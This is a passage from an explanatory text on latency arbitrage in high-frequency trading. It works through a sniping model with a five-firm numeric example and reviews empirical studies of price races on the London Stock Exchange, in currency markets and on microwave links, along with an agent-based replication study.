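- Investors arrive at random to buy or sell one share immediately, for reasons that have nothing to do with the next jump.
- Trading firms have no costs of processing orders and don't mind risk or unwanted shares. They can quote any price, because there is no tick.
- The exchange handles messages one at a time. If several arrive together, it processes them in random order.

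The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model would quote no spread in this market, because no customer knows more than the dealer. Competing firms would also quote no spread if they could always cancel their old quotes after a price jump before anyone traded against them. The spread exists only because the exchange may process another trader's message before the cancellation.

In equilibrium, one firm quotes and the others wait to snipe. Call the number of fast firms N. A jump smaller than the half-spread does no harm, because taking the quote would then cost a sniper more than it gained. A larger jump gives a successful sniper the part of the jump beyond the half-spread. Let the "expected excess" be the average of that amount over all jumps, with small jumps counted as zero. The firm that quotes loses the race N − 1 times out of N, so its income per minute is

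quoting = investor arrivals × half-spread − jump rate × expected excess × (N − 1)/N

Each of the other firms wins one race in N:

sniping = jump rate × expected excess × 1/N

Any firm can change roles, so neither role can pay better than the other for long. If the two incomes are equal, moving the loss to the other side gives

investor arrivals × half-spread = jump rate × expected excess

N drops out of the equation. The quoting firm sometimes cancels its quote in time, but it gives up its own chance to snipe while it quotes. The half-spread has to cover both its actual losses and that forgone chance, which together equal the whole expected excess.

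### A case with five firms

Suppose nine investors arrive each minute on average, and the value jumps once a minute on average, by five cents. With a half-spread of h cents, the condition is

9h = 1 × (5 − h)

so h is 0.5 cent. Investors pay 9 × 0.5, or 4.5 cents a minute, and the prize for winning a race is also 4.5 cents. With five fast firms, each sniper expects a fifth of that prize, 0.9 cent a minute. The firm that quotes collects 4.5 cents from investors and loses 4.5 cents in four races out of five, which also leaves 0.9 cent.

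The next table gives the incomes at that half-spread and at two others, in cents per minute.

| Half-spread | Investors pay | Prize for snipers | Income from quoting | Income from sniping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.6 | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.88 | 0.88 |

At a half-spread of 0.6 cent, quoting pays more than twice as much as sniping, so a sniper would offer a slightly better price and take the investors' business. At 0.4 cent, the quoting firm would rather withdraw its quotes and snipe. Competition between the five firms therefore lowers the half-spread to 0.5 cent but not below it.

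The five incomes add up to 4.5 cents, exactly what investors pay. Sniping only moves money between fast firms, and the only outside money comes from investors.

The model also explains why firms offer few shares at the best price. After a jump, snipers take everything on offer, but most investors want less than that. Suppose only three of the nine investors want a second share. The half-spread h on that share must then satisfy 3h = 5 − h, so it is 1.25 cents. A large investor therefore pays more per share even though nobody suspects the investor of having private information.

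### What happens to the money

The calculation has treated speed as free. If each fast firm has to spend a fixed amount per minute on links, chips and space in the data centre, new firms will enter as long as their share of the income exceeds this cost. Entry stops when

number of fast firms × cost of speed per firm = jump rate × expected excess = investor arrivals × half-spread

Firms together then spend as much on speed as they earn from quoting and sniping, which equals what investors pay through the spread. In the example, five firms enter if speed costs each firm 0.9 cent a minute, ten if it costs 0.45 cent, and three if it costs 1.5 cents. In each case, they spend a total of 4.5 cents a minute. Competition removes the firms' profits, but investors still pay half a cent each, and the money goes to the suppliers of speed.

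A slow firm can't quote investors a better price, because it would lose every race and need the same 0.5 cent to break even.

These equations do not include reaction time. If all five firms buy equipment that is ten times faster, Mara's quote is stale for a tenth as long, but a rival still takes it after four jumps out of five and gains the same 4.5 cents. The prize depends on how often and how far the value jumps. With two jumps a minute, the half-spread rises to about 0.91 cent and the prize to about 8.2 cents a minute.

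The firms would gain from an agreement to stay slow, but each would have a reason to break it. Five slow firms would share the 4.5 cents, spend nothing on speed and earn 0.9 cents each. One of them could then spend 0.9 cents on speed, cancel ahead of every sniper and keep all 4.5 cents from the investors, for a net income of 3.6 cents. The others would earn nothing until they also paid for speed. Once all five had paid, each would again earn 0.9 cents before the cost of speed and nothing after it.

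Budish, Cramton and Shim give the example of Spread Networks, which in 2010 completed a nearly straight fibre cable between Chicago and New York at a cost of about $300 million. The cable cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it too slow for these races, and by the time of the paper they had cut the round trip to 8.1 milliseconds.

### Seven years of futures and fund prices

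If the argument is right, faster equipment should shorten arbitrage opportunities without making them less profitable. Budish, Cramton and Shim tested this with millisecond data from 2005 to 2011 on S&P 500 futures and SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the index.

The two prices moved almost perfectly together over an hour or a minute, but the link nearly disappeared over much shorter intervals. In 2011 the correlation between their price changes was about 0.10 over ten milliseconds and 0.008 over one millisecond, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation over any given short interval had risen over the years as firms got faster, but there was always a shorter interval over which the prices seemed unrelated. During such an interval, a trader who had seen one price knew something about the other that its quotes did not yet reflect.

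The paper then looked for moments when a trader could have bought one security and sold the other at a profit after paying the spread in both markets.

| | 2005 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration of an opportunity | 97 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds |
| Median profit per unit traded | about 0.08 index point | about 0.08 index point |

The duration of the opportunities fell by more than 90% while the profit stayed about the same. A profit of 0.08 index point is $4 per futures contract, or 0.8 cent per fund share. There were about 800 opportunities on an average day and many more in turbulent periods such as the 2008 financial crisis. The increase in turbulent periods also fits the model, in which more jumps mean more rents.

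The profits come to roughly $75 million a year in just one pair of securities. This estimate assumes that a firm could have traded at the quotes in the data, and it is scaled up from part of the fund's trading to all of it. The stable profit per opportunity is stronger evidence for the argument than the annual total because it doesn't depend on the scaling.

### Arbitrage that does no harm

In the model, every price gap follows news, so every successful arbitrage trade causes a loss for a liquidity provider. Foucault and colleagues argue that gaps also arise from temporary price pressure, and that closing those gaps helps everyone involved. They studied currency markets, where any two of the exchange rates among three currencies imply the third.

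Suppose one euro costs 1.20 dollars or 0.80 pounds, and one pound costs 1.50 dollars. The rates agree, because 0.80 × 1.50 is 1.20. Now the dealers who trade euros for dollars raise their price to 1.2006. Ignoring spreads, an arbitrageur can spend 1,200,000 dollars on 800,000 pounds, exchange them for a million euros and sell the euros for 1,200,600 dollars. The profit is $600 in either of two cases:

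| | News makes the euro more valuable | Dealers have run short of euros |
|---|---|---|
| Why they raise the price | The old price is wrong | They want to attract sellers |
| What happens next | The other rates adjust to the new price | The price returns to 1.20 |
| A dealer elsewhere who trades at the old price | Sells too cheaply and loses | Earns the usual half-spread |
| Combined gain of dealers and arbitrageur | Zero | Positive |

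The first kind of arbitrage is called toxic. In the second kind, the arbitrageur buys euros from dealers who have enough and sells them to dealers who need them. The dealers who sell at the old price have no reason to regret it.

Foucault and colleagues examined every order placed in 2003 and 2004 on Reuters D-3000, a trading system for currency dealers. They found 172,044 gaps between the exchange rates of the dollar, euro and pound that offered a profit of at least 0.2 basis points (0.002%). They attributed a gap to price pressure if the rate that opened it had moved back towards its old level by the time the gap closed. Otherwise they attributed it to news and called it toxic. Of the gaps, 83,488, or 48%, were toxic. On an average day, an arbitrageur's trade ended 63% of the toxic gaps and a dealer's new quote ended the rest. The average toxic gap was worth about $65 on the smallest trade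 the system allowed, one million units of currency.

Days with more toxic gaps had wider spreads, which make trading more expensive, whereas the number of harmless gaps made no significant difference. When the toxic share of gaps was one standard deviation higher (a typical day-to-day variation), the average quoted spread was 2.3% wider. These comparisons controlled for volatility and for spreads on EBS, the main competing system, so general market stress is less likely to explain the result.

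Arbitrageurs react faster when narrow spreads make trading cheap, so comparing days can't isolate the effect of speed on spreads. The study therefore used a change in technology. Until July 2003, traders had to type orders into the Reuters system by hand. Reuters then allowed programs to send them, and arbitrageurs were among the first to use the new connection. The share of toxic gaps that ended with an arbitrageur's trade rose by about 3.5 percentage points, and toxic gaps closed about 115 milliseconds sooner. Each additional percentage point widened the quoted spread by an estimated 0.063 basis point, about 3% of the average. The 3.5-point rise thus implies an increase of about 0.22 basis point, roughly a tenth of the average spread.

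Foucault and colleagues calculate that one additional percentage point cost traders about $131,000 a day in the three currency pairs. They multiply trading volume by the increase in the full spread. The usual measure, half the spread for each immediate trade, would give a cost of about $66,000 a day.

These results support the claim that sniping widens spreads, but they qualify the claim that faster technology changes nothing. In the model of Budish, Cramton and Shim, the same firms quote and snipe, so new equipment helps both roles equally. Foucault and colleagues instead model dealers who specialise in one market and arbitrageurs who trade across markets, so the spread depends on the relative cost of speed for the two sides. Automatic order entry helped the arbitrageurs more, so spreads widened. Technology that mainly helps liquidity providers should narrow spreads, and Foucault and colleagues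 cite a later study in which faster co-location for liquidity providers improved liquidity.

The distinction also means that part of the $75 million may be payment for a service. Some gaps between the futures and the fund may have opened because a large investor's selling briefly pushed the futures down. An arbitrageur who bought those futures and sold the fund to Mara moved some of the selling to a market with more buyers, and Mara earned her half-spread. Several arbitrageurs would still have raced to provide this service, so harmless gaps can also lead to excessive spending on speed.

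Traders can't always tell the two kinds of gap apart in time. The model in *Toxic Arbitrage* assumes that dealers leave their quotes in place when a gap is harmless, so the arbitrageur always gets to trade. In the data, an arbitrageur's trade ended only 47% of the harmless gaps. Some of the rest may have closed because the dealers who needed euros withdrew their unusual price, and others because dealers cancelled quotes that would have made them money. The paper classifies each gap by what the price did afterwards. When the futures jump, Mara has a few microseconds to decide whether to cancel, and she doesn't yet know what the price will do.

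## How large latency arbitrage is

When a rival sniped Mara's quote, five messages reached the exchange, but the public feed showed only one trade. The three other rivals' late orders and Mara's failed cancel did not change the order book. Anyone studying the public record would see a purchase followed by a price rise, just as they would if Kyle's insider had bought.

Researchers who have only public data therefore tend to count opportunities instead of races. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024), for example, counts an opportunity whenever the midpoint jumps to more than a cent above the previous best ask or more than a cent below the previous best bid. Such a count doesn't show whether anyone could have traded in time, or how many tried. For the same reason, Aquilina and colleagues treat estimates based on price differences between US exchanges as upper bounds. Narrower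 estimates are more reliable but hard to generalise. Budish, Cramton and Shim's estimate of $75 million a year covers one pair of securities, and another estimate, of about £4.2 million a year, covers stale prices in British dark pools.

More precise timestamps don't solve the problem. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) followed the public feed for Nasdaq futures on the Chicago exchange CME for more than a year. The matching engine often processed consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart, in a pattern that resembled a race after trades. But Maciejewski leaves open why the orders arrived so close together.

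### Two billion messages from London

The losers of a race appear in the private messages between traders and the exchange. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain these messages from the London Stock Exchange, and Aquilina and colleagues analysed them. The data cover all stocks in the FTSE 350, an index of the 350 largest companies on the exchange, over 43 trading days between 17 August and 16 October 2015. The roughly 2.2 billion messages include the exchange's notices that an immediate-or-cancel order had found nothing to trade against or that a cancel request had arrived too late. A single clock timestamped every message at the outer edge of the exchange's network, the last point at which a trader's equipment affects the message's speed.

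A group of messages counted as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one of them tried to trade against the resting orders, and another tried either to do the same or to cancel.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second could not have been a reaction to the first.

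For the last condition, Aquilina and colleagues set a time window short enough that the sender of the second message could not have known what happened to the first. The window was the time the exchange took to answer the first message, typically about 150 microseconds, plus 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction to such an answer in their data. They capped the window at 500 microseconds because in a longer one the second trader might have seen fresh news from elsewhere.

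The profit from a race is the difference between the race price and the midpoint ten seconds later, multiplied by the number of shares on offer. If the midpoint did not change during those ten seconds, the race for Mara's quote was worth the $45 that her rival gained. It would have been worth the same if Mara's cancel had arrived first, because she would have avoided losing $45.

### Small prizes and many races

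| | FTSE 100 (the 100 largest companies) | FTSE 250 (the next 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Races per stock per day | 537 | 70 |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% | 17% |
| Average profit per share traded | 0.48 tick | 0.77 tick |
| Average profit per race | £1.95 | £1.55 |
| Average profit per stock per day | £1,047 | £108 |

The first successful message most often beat the first failed one by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after a loser's but got through its gateway sooner. All the day's races in an average FTSE 100 stock took 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day.

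In 29% of races, the winner had a loss after ten seconds, and in 8% the winner had a loss throughout those ten seconds. A sniper never loses in the model of Budish, Cramton and Shim, because the public signal gives the exact value of the security. The London traders were apparently racing on signals that were right most of the time.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They also lost more races than anyone else, as one would expect if several firms are about equally fast and small random differences decide who wins.

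In the model, fast firms take turns quoting and sniping, but in London the roles were less evenly split. The top six firms did about 80% of the trading against resting orders in races, but placed only 42% of the resting orders that traded. Four of the six were mainly snipers, taking about five times as much in races as they provided. The average race had three attempts to trade and 0.4 attempts to cancel. The top six tried to cancel in 35% of the races over their own quotes, and everyone else in 8%. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a slower firm is notified that its quote has traded before it realises the quote is stale.

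The example with five fast firms showed that slow firms break even at the same spread as fast ones, so they can survive in this role.

### From half a tick to $5 billion

Investors and other traders paid an average spread of 3.17 basis points (0.0317%) from the midpoint to trade immediately. The price impact of trades in races was 31% of all price impact and 33% of this spread. After the price moved, liquidity providers had lost an average of 1.83 basis points on trades in races and earned 0.23 on other trades. The fastest firms lost nearly as much per trade in races as the others did.

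Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points (£53 per £1 million) of trading outside races. Aquilina and colleagues call this a latency arbitrage tax.

The tax also gives an estimate of how much cheaper trading would be without sniping. In the model of the previous section, sniping was the only reason for a spread, so the spread would disappear completely. Real spreads must also cover losses to traders with private information. An extended version of the model includes both, and it implies that the proportional fall in the spread would be

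race profits ÷ spread paid in trades outside races

This is 0.53 basis points of non-race volume divided by about 3.2 basis points, or 17%. The formula assumes that spreads can take any value. Where the spread is already one tick, the benefit would be more shares on offer at the best price.

The 17% is smaller than the 33% because a sniper pays the half-spread, so only part of the price move is profit. For an average FTSE 100 stock, the midpoint moved by about 5 basis points in a race and the sniper paid about 3 to trade, which left about 2.

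Total profits in the sample averaged about £132,000 a day. They rose and fell with trading volume, which explained 81% of their daily variation, so Aquilina and colleagues applied the rate of 0.42 basis points to trading elsewhere. They estimated profits of about £60 million a year for British shares and $4.8 billion for shares worldwide in 2018. Their estimate for 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile, was $7 billion.

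### How much depends on the definition

The results are most sensitive to how close together messages must be to count as a race.

| Longest gap allowed | Races per FTSE 100 stock per day | Share of all volume in races | Implied cut in the cost of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| 100 microseconds | 389 | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Main method (about 200 on average) | 537 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
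| 500 microseconds | 720 | 34.9% | 28.1% |
| 1 millisecond | 768 | 40.0% | 35.4% |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 43.7% | 41.6% |

The average profit per share stays close to half a tick in every row, so the total depends mainly on how much trading counts as racing. A 50-microsecond window misses races in which the loser was somewhat slower, while a three-millisecond window includes them but also counts traders who had time to see the first trade and react to it. The two ends of the table correspond to $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion a year worldwide. Within the main window, requiring three participants instead of two would lower the implied saving from 17% to about 10%.

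Coincidence explains very few of the races. If messages arrived independently, two that could form a race would arrive within 500 microseconds of each other about four times a day in an average FTSE 100 stock, or 13 times if the whole day were as busy as its busiest half hour. These estimates may understate coincidences, since Maciejewski found that activity in Nasdaq futures comes in strong bursts. But when several traders go for the same quote within microseconds, they are probably reacting to the same information.

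The traders in a race may have been reacting to information that wasn't public. The London method's four conditions depend on the timing and outcomes of messages, which don't show what the traders knew. Subscribers to a service like Truth API would race each other for the quotes of a market maker without the feed, and the method would count this as latency arbitrage. The method can also miss latency arbitrage. If one firm receives public news so early that the others see they are too late and don't send an order, there is no failed message, so the method doesn't count a race.

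Some races may also do less harm than the word "tax" suggests. In about 12% of all races, the best price had just changed in a way that suggests somebody had posted an unusually attractive order, as execution algorithms do in the model of Li, Wang and Ye. If fast firms race to trade with such an order, whoever posted it gets the trade they wanted.

The worldwide estimate is less certain than the London one. US exchanges account for about $2.8 billion of the $4.8 billion, although the data contain no US trades. A US stock trades on many more exchanges than a British stock does, so a single price jump can start more races, and the London rate may be too low for the US. Aquilina and colleagues did not adjust for such differences. Their volume data exclude dark pools, which lowers the estimate, and include opening and closing auctions for some exchanges, which raises it. The total also excludes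 futures, currencies and bonds, even though many of the most mechanical arbitrage opportunities involve them.

The data are 11 years old, but Aldridge still relied on them in September 2026 for direct evidence of races. Repeating the study elsewhere requires the same kind of messages, which Aquilina and colleagues believed most regulators did not collect.

A newer figure comes from a dispute at Eurex, where the fastest firms start replying to an incoming message before they have read all of it. *Latency as Alpha*, by the newsletter writer goghieas, reports a claim by the company Mosaic Finance that this practice produced up to €600 million in excess profits over three years. Eurex rejects the accusations. The upper figure would average €200 million a year, more than twice the $85 million that the London rate implies for share trading at Eurex's parent company in 2018. The accusation is weak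 evidence for the amount, but it is a reminder that futures may matter as much as shares.

### Rain on the microwave links

Weather provides a test that doesn't depend on how a race is defined. In 2011 and 2012, only a small group of firms could send prices from Chicago to the New York area by microwave. Heavy rain and snow disrupt microwaves, so these firms then had to use the slower cable that others used. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) compares trading with and without these interruptions.

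In the working-paper version, Shkilko and Sokolov (2016) used rain and snow records from 83 weather stations between the two cities and prices for the 100 most traded exchange-traded funds, both in 15-minute intervals. They classed about a tenth of the intervals as having the heaviest precipitation and controlled for market volatility. On wet days, fund prices responded to Chicago prices about two milliseconds later, which matches the difference in transmission time between microwave and cable. In the published results, adverse selection fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs by up to 5.2% during the disruptions.

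Gloomy weather's effect on the traders themselves probably doesn't explain the results. They were similar when Shkilko and Sokolov used only precipitation in Ohio, which all the microwave routes crossed but where few financial firms are based. Trading costs for the futures in Chicago also didn't change in the rain, which makes sense if news about stock indexes mostly travels from Chicago to New York, since snipers in Chicago would have little use for the microwave link.

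In the winter of 2012–13, one microwave company started selling the latest prices to anyone who subscribed, and others soon did the same. After that, rain no longer had a measurable effect. Trading costs in the 100 funds were also lower in the three months after the change than in the three months before.

Bill Harts, who headed an HFT lobby group called the Modern Markets Initiative, took this as support for his industry, reasoning that costs rose while only a few firms had microwaves and fell because the technology spread. The results do suggest that wider access helped. But the before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the repeated spells of rain, because anything else that happened that winter could also have affected costs. Wider access also doesn't end racing. Six firms still won most of the London races, which took place more than two years later.

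The 5.2% from the rain study and the 17% from London measure different things. Rain removed one group's speed advantage on one route, but everyone could still race over the cable, and exchanges still processed messages one at a time. The fall in costs during rain fits Foucault, Kozhan and Tham's argument about relative speed better than the simplest model of Budish, Cramton and Shim, in which speed doesn't affect the spread.

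Baron, Brogaard, Hagströmer and Kirilenko calculated the trading profits of a large set of HFT firms from Swedish exchange data in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2019). According to Aquilina and colleagues, the study found that relatively faster firms earned significantly more. Many of the firms traded mostly against other people's quotes, and such trades made up 88% of volume for a firm at the 90th percentile. But the study doesn't separate sniping from other sources of profit, and a firm that buys the best equipment may also have better forecasts.

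### A simulated market with two exchanges

In a simulation, unlike in these studies, a researcher can remove the arbitrageur and run the market again to see what the same traders would have gained. Elaine Wah and Michael Wellman published an influential model of this kind in 2013 and extended it in 2016. In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild the 2016 version from its published description.

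The model has one stock, one or two exchanges, and between 24 and 238 ordinary traders, who arrive and choose to buy or sell at random. Each trader sees the quotes on a home exchange immediately but learns about the other exchange from a delayed feed. An arbitrageur sees both without delay. Whenever the bid on one exchange is more than 0.1% above the ask on the other, the arbitrageur buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one. It has no competitors, so the model measures the effect of seeing prices sooner but not the effect of arbitrageurs racing each other.

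Wah and Wellman measured each trader's surplus, the total gain from trading given what the shares are worth to that trader. They found that the arbitrageur usually reduced the other traders' surplus by more than it earned. Splitting the market between two exchanges had mixed effects.

Ratliff-Crain and colleagues ran each experiment 500,000 times, ten times as often as the original. Their version matched the published surplus for a single exchange but not for two. Related code that Wah and Wellman's research group released in 2016 didn't reproduce the published surplus either, even for a single exchange. The code also contained an apparent bug that treated sell orders as buy orders when choosing an exchange.

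Much of the difference came from a rule that the original paper described in two sentences. Traders normally hold out for a better price, but they accept the current quote if it gives them enough of the gain they wanted. In an invented example, a buyer values the stock at 1,050. Her home exchange offers it at 1,010, and the delayed feed still shows an offer of 1,005 on the other exchange that somebody has already taken.

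- In the version by Ratliff-Crain and colleagues, she bids 1,005, the lowest price she can see. Her order goes to the other exchange, finds nothing and waits there at 1,005. The arbitrageur has no use for it.
- Under the rule in the released code, she sends an order at her full valuation of 1,050 because she expects to pay less. The order goes to the other exchange and waits there at 1,050. The arbitrageur buys at 1,010 on her home exchange and sells to her at 1,050, so she gains nothing.

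Ratliff-Crain and colleagues then used the second rule in their own version. The table shows average surplus in one of the three simulated environments, with 24 ordinary traders and a feed delayed by 100 time steps.

| | Original paper | Rebuilt from the description | Rebuilt with the code's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 10,383 | 10,425 | 10,425 |
| Two exchanges, no arbitrageur | 10,373 | 12,353 | 10,165 |
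| Two exchanges with an arbitrageur: ordinary traders | 5,919 | 11,087 | 4,886 |
| Two exchanges with an arbitrageur: the arbitrageur | 3,487 | 477 | 4,279 |

In the original model, the arbitrageur reduced the ordinary traders' surplus by 43%. In the version rebuilt from the description, it reduced their surplus by 10%, and they were still better off than on a single exchange. When the rebuilt model used the rule from the code, its results were much closer to the original's. It reproduced nearly all the original's rankings of surplus, but not the exact amounts in any setting with a delay.

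In most settings with a delay, the arbitrageur made ordinary traders worse off under either rule. Both the size of the loss and whether two exchanges are worse than one depend heavily on how carelessly those traders send their orders. The comparison between the two rules is also incomplete. Wah and Wellman had searched for a mix of strategies that no trader would want to leave, and Ratliff-Crain and colleagues used that mix in all their versions. Traders following a different rule might have settled on other strategies, which could change the results again.

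## What fast trading does to trading costs and price discovery

A program like Mara's can make money in three ways within the same minute. It quotes prices to investors who want to trade immediately. It snipes other firms' quotes when the futures jump. And if it notices somebody repeatedly buying the same share in small amounts, it can buy too and sell later at a higher price, a strategy economists call order anticipation. Most studies of high-frequency trading measure some mixture of the three, although each should affect other traders differently.

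| Activity | Bid-ask spread | Depth (shares on offer) | Information in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting | Narrower, if a fast program avoids losses on stale quotes | More at the best price | Quotes follow public news without a trade |
| Sniping | Wider | Less | Public news reaches prices slightly sooner |
| Order anticipation | Little direct effect | Less for the later pieces of a large order | The order's information reaches prices sooner, but research pays less |

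The spread is a poor measure of what order anticipation costs large traders. Suppose a pension fund buys 100,000 shares in pieces of 500, and fast firms recognise the pattern after the first 20,000. If their buying raises the price of the remaining 80,000 shares by two cents, the fund pays $1,600 more. If fast quoting has also cut the half-spread by half a cent, the fund saves $500 on the whole order. The fund is still $1,100 worse off, although someone who buys 500 shares once benefits from the narrower spread.

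### When New York's quotes became automatic

Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange typed most changes to the best bid and ask by hand, and they could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed, so trading programs could see current prices and respond at once. Spreads had been falling for years while algorithmic trading grew. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, used the software's introduction to test whether the growth in algorithmic trading had caused spreads to fall.

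The exchange switched six stocks to automatic quotes on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others over the next two months and the rest on 27 May. In between, some stocks had automatic quotes and others did not, so a general market trend can't explain a difference between the two groups. In the working-paper version, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008) made this comparison for 1,082 stocks. Electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active fifth. For the largest fifth of companies, the quoted half-spread fell by 0.50 basis points, and the half-spread that traders actually paid fell by 0.17, or 17 cents on a $10,000 trade. In 2001–05, these half-spreads averaged about 5.3 and 3.7 basis points for such companies.

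The half-spread a trader pays consists of price impact, measured here over the next five minutes, and the realized spread, which the liquidity provider keeps. If a buyer pays one cent above the midpoint and the midpoint then rises by 0.6 cent, the provider keeps 0.4 cent. In the larger stocks, price impact fell by more than the spread did, so providers kept more of each trade than before. Hendershott and colleagues had expected more programs to increase competition and reduce providers' revenues. They suggest that few firms had good programs in 2003 and that rivals needed time to build theirs.

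Prices also began to move more through revised quotes and less through trades. When index futures rise, a program that offers IBM shares can cancel its offer and post a higher one before anyone buys. The price then reflects the news, and the program's owner avoids the loss from selling at the old price.

Depth also fell, but by less than the spread. An increase in algorithmic trading that cut the quoted spread by 10% cut the quantity on offer, about $92,000 on average, by 4%. A trader who wanted all of the old quantity would pay a 10% narrower spread on 96% of it. Hendershott and colleagues calculate that this trader still gains unless the spread on the last 4% is more than 240% wider than before, which they consider very unlikely. Their calculation covers an order about as large as the displayed quote, not a pension fund's order many times that size.

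The experiment is good evidence that automation lowered trading costs in large stocks, but weaker evidence about the effect of speed itself. Its measure of algorithmic trading includes the programs that split up pension funds' orders, and the changes came years before microwave links. There was no reliable effect for the two smallest fifths of companies, but most of these switched on the last day, which left little to compare. Aquilina and colleagues cite studies that place most of the fall in trading costs between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Replacing clerks with computers may have brought most of the benefit, with much less coming from making fast computers slightly faster.

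### A market maker on two exchanges

Menkveld (2013), in *High frequency trading and the new market makers*, followed one large HFT firm that traded Dutch shares on Euronext, the established exchange, and Chi-X, a new rival. The firm took part in 8.1% of trades on Euronext and 64.4% on Chi-X. In four out of five of its trades, another trader accepted its quote.

According to an earlier version of *High frequency trading and the new market makers*, the firm earned €1.55 per trade on the spread, after fees, and lost €0.68 on the shares it held. Positions held for less than five seconds made money, and longer ones lost more than the short ones made, as one would expect of a business that earns the spread and wants to get rid of its shares quickly. By quoting on both exchanges, the firm could buy from a seller on one and sell to a buyer on the other, which made the new exchange usable while it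 had few other customers.

The firm clearly illustrates the quoting in the table, but it may not be typical. Four of the six firms that won most of the London races mainly took other traders' quotes.

### Price changes that last and price changes that fade

Foucault and colleagues sorted currency price gaps into those caused by news and those caused by temporary pressure, but a single price change can have both causes. If a fund's selling pushes the price from 10.00 to 9.96 and the price recovers to 9.99 within a minute, one cent of the fall was lasting and three were temporary. A trader who buys at 9.96 reduces the temporary error and gives the fund a better price, while one who sells at 9.96 increases the error.

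*High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) examined how buying and selling by high-frequency trading (HFT) firms relates to lasting and temporary price changes. The 2013 working-paper version used Nasdaq records of 26 HFT firms in 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009. The firms accounted for about 42% of trading in large stocks and 18% in small ones. It estimated the relationship for each stock and day, using a statistical model that split second-by-second price changes into lasting and temporary parts.

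Overall, HFT firms traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary ones. Their unexpected net buying of $10,000 in a large stock was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.21 basis points. The pattern was usually stronger on the most volatile tenth of days. The averages provide no evidence that HFT firms mainly push prices away from their proper level, although some firms may do so some of the time.

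The HFT firms improved prices only through orders that took other traders' quotes. Their own resting orders had the opposite effect, because other traders took them just before lasting price changes. These resting orders lost money before Nasdaq's rebates, which made them profitable in large stocks. The trades that improved prices therefore also cost liquidity providers money, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model, where the dealer loses money to informed traders, whose trades move prices toward the asset's true value.

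The firms' trades predicted price changes over the next three or four seconds at most. Some of this advantage came from public sources such as economic announcements and the balance of buyers and sellers in the order book. After announcements, HFT firms took quotes in the direction of the news, but they provided even more liquidity to others trading in that direction, so on balance they didn't impose adverse selection at those moments. Brogaard and colleagues also cite work by Hirschey, who found that buying by HFT firms predicts later buying by everyone else. The firms may therefore be partly predicting other people's orders rather than using knowledge about the company.

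The study covers a market where HFT firms were already active, so it can't show how prices would have moved without them. The Taiwan Stock Exchange provides a closer test, because in 2020 it replaced auctions every few seconds with continuous trading, which makes speed more valuable. A 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Aldridge, found that prices became significantly more efficient for small and medium-sized companies but only marginally so for large ones. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in the smaller stocks lost more.

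### Large orders that take hours

An institution that spreads a purchase over hours cares how far the price moves before it finishes. The usual measure is implementation shortfall, the difference between the average price paid and the price when buying began. If a fund starts buying when the price is 100.00 and pays 100.10 on average, its shortfall is 10 basis points.

van Kervel and Menkveld (2019), in *High‐Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, compared such orders with the trades of HFT firms in Sweden, where the exchange published the names of the firms behind each trade. In the working-paper version, van Kervel and Menkveld (2016) had records of 5,910 orders from four institutions between 2011 and early 2013. An average order was worth $1.94 million, about 4% of a day's trading in the stock, and consisted of 135 trades.

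For about the first hour of an institution's order, the ten largest HFT firms together traded against it, selling while the institution bought. If the order went on for several hours, they began buying too. The institution's shortfall averaged 7.4 basis points. It was 3.4 basis points lower when the firms traded against the order by one standard deviation more, and 12.5 basis points higher when they traded with it by one standard deviation more.

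Three theories predict different patterns when an institution buys. A market maker sells to the institution at a slightly raised price, which later falls back. A predator knows from the start that the institution has to buy, so it buys early and sells to the institution near the end. A "back-runner" has to discover the order first, then infers that the buyer has good information and buys too. The early selling looks like market making, but the evidence fits back-running best, because HFT firms joined late and the orders they joined were followed by larger price changes that lasted.

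Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim that HFT firms caused the increase of 12.5 points. If a fund buys because a company is worth more than people think, the price may rise whether or not anyone follows. They also compared the orders with periods when market conditions were similar but none of the four institutions was trading. In those periods, HFT firms still traded against price moves but did not trade with them, so they were probably reacting to the orders. A one-standard-deviation increase in HFT firms' trading alongside an order was associated with about $3,000 in extra cost for the institution and about $1,200 more profit for the HFT firms. Most of the extra cost therefore went to others, perhaps intermediaries that the data don't identify.

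Human brokers could also profit from knowing about large orders, since they handled their clients' orders. The practice may even be less common now. HFT firms may also lose money taking the other side of ordinary orders in the hope of finding a large one. If so, the large orders subsidise the small ones.

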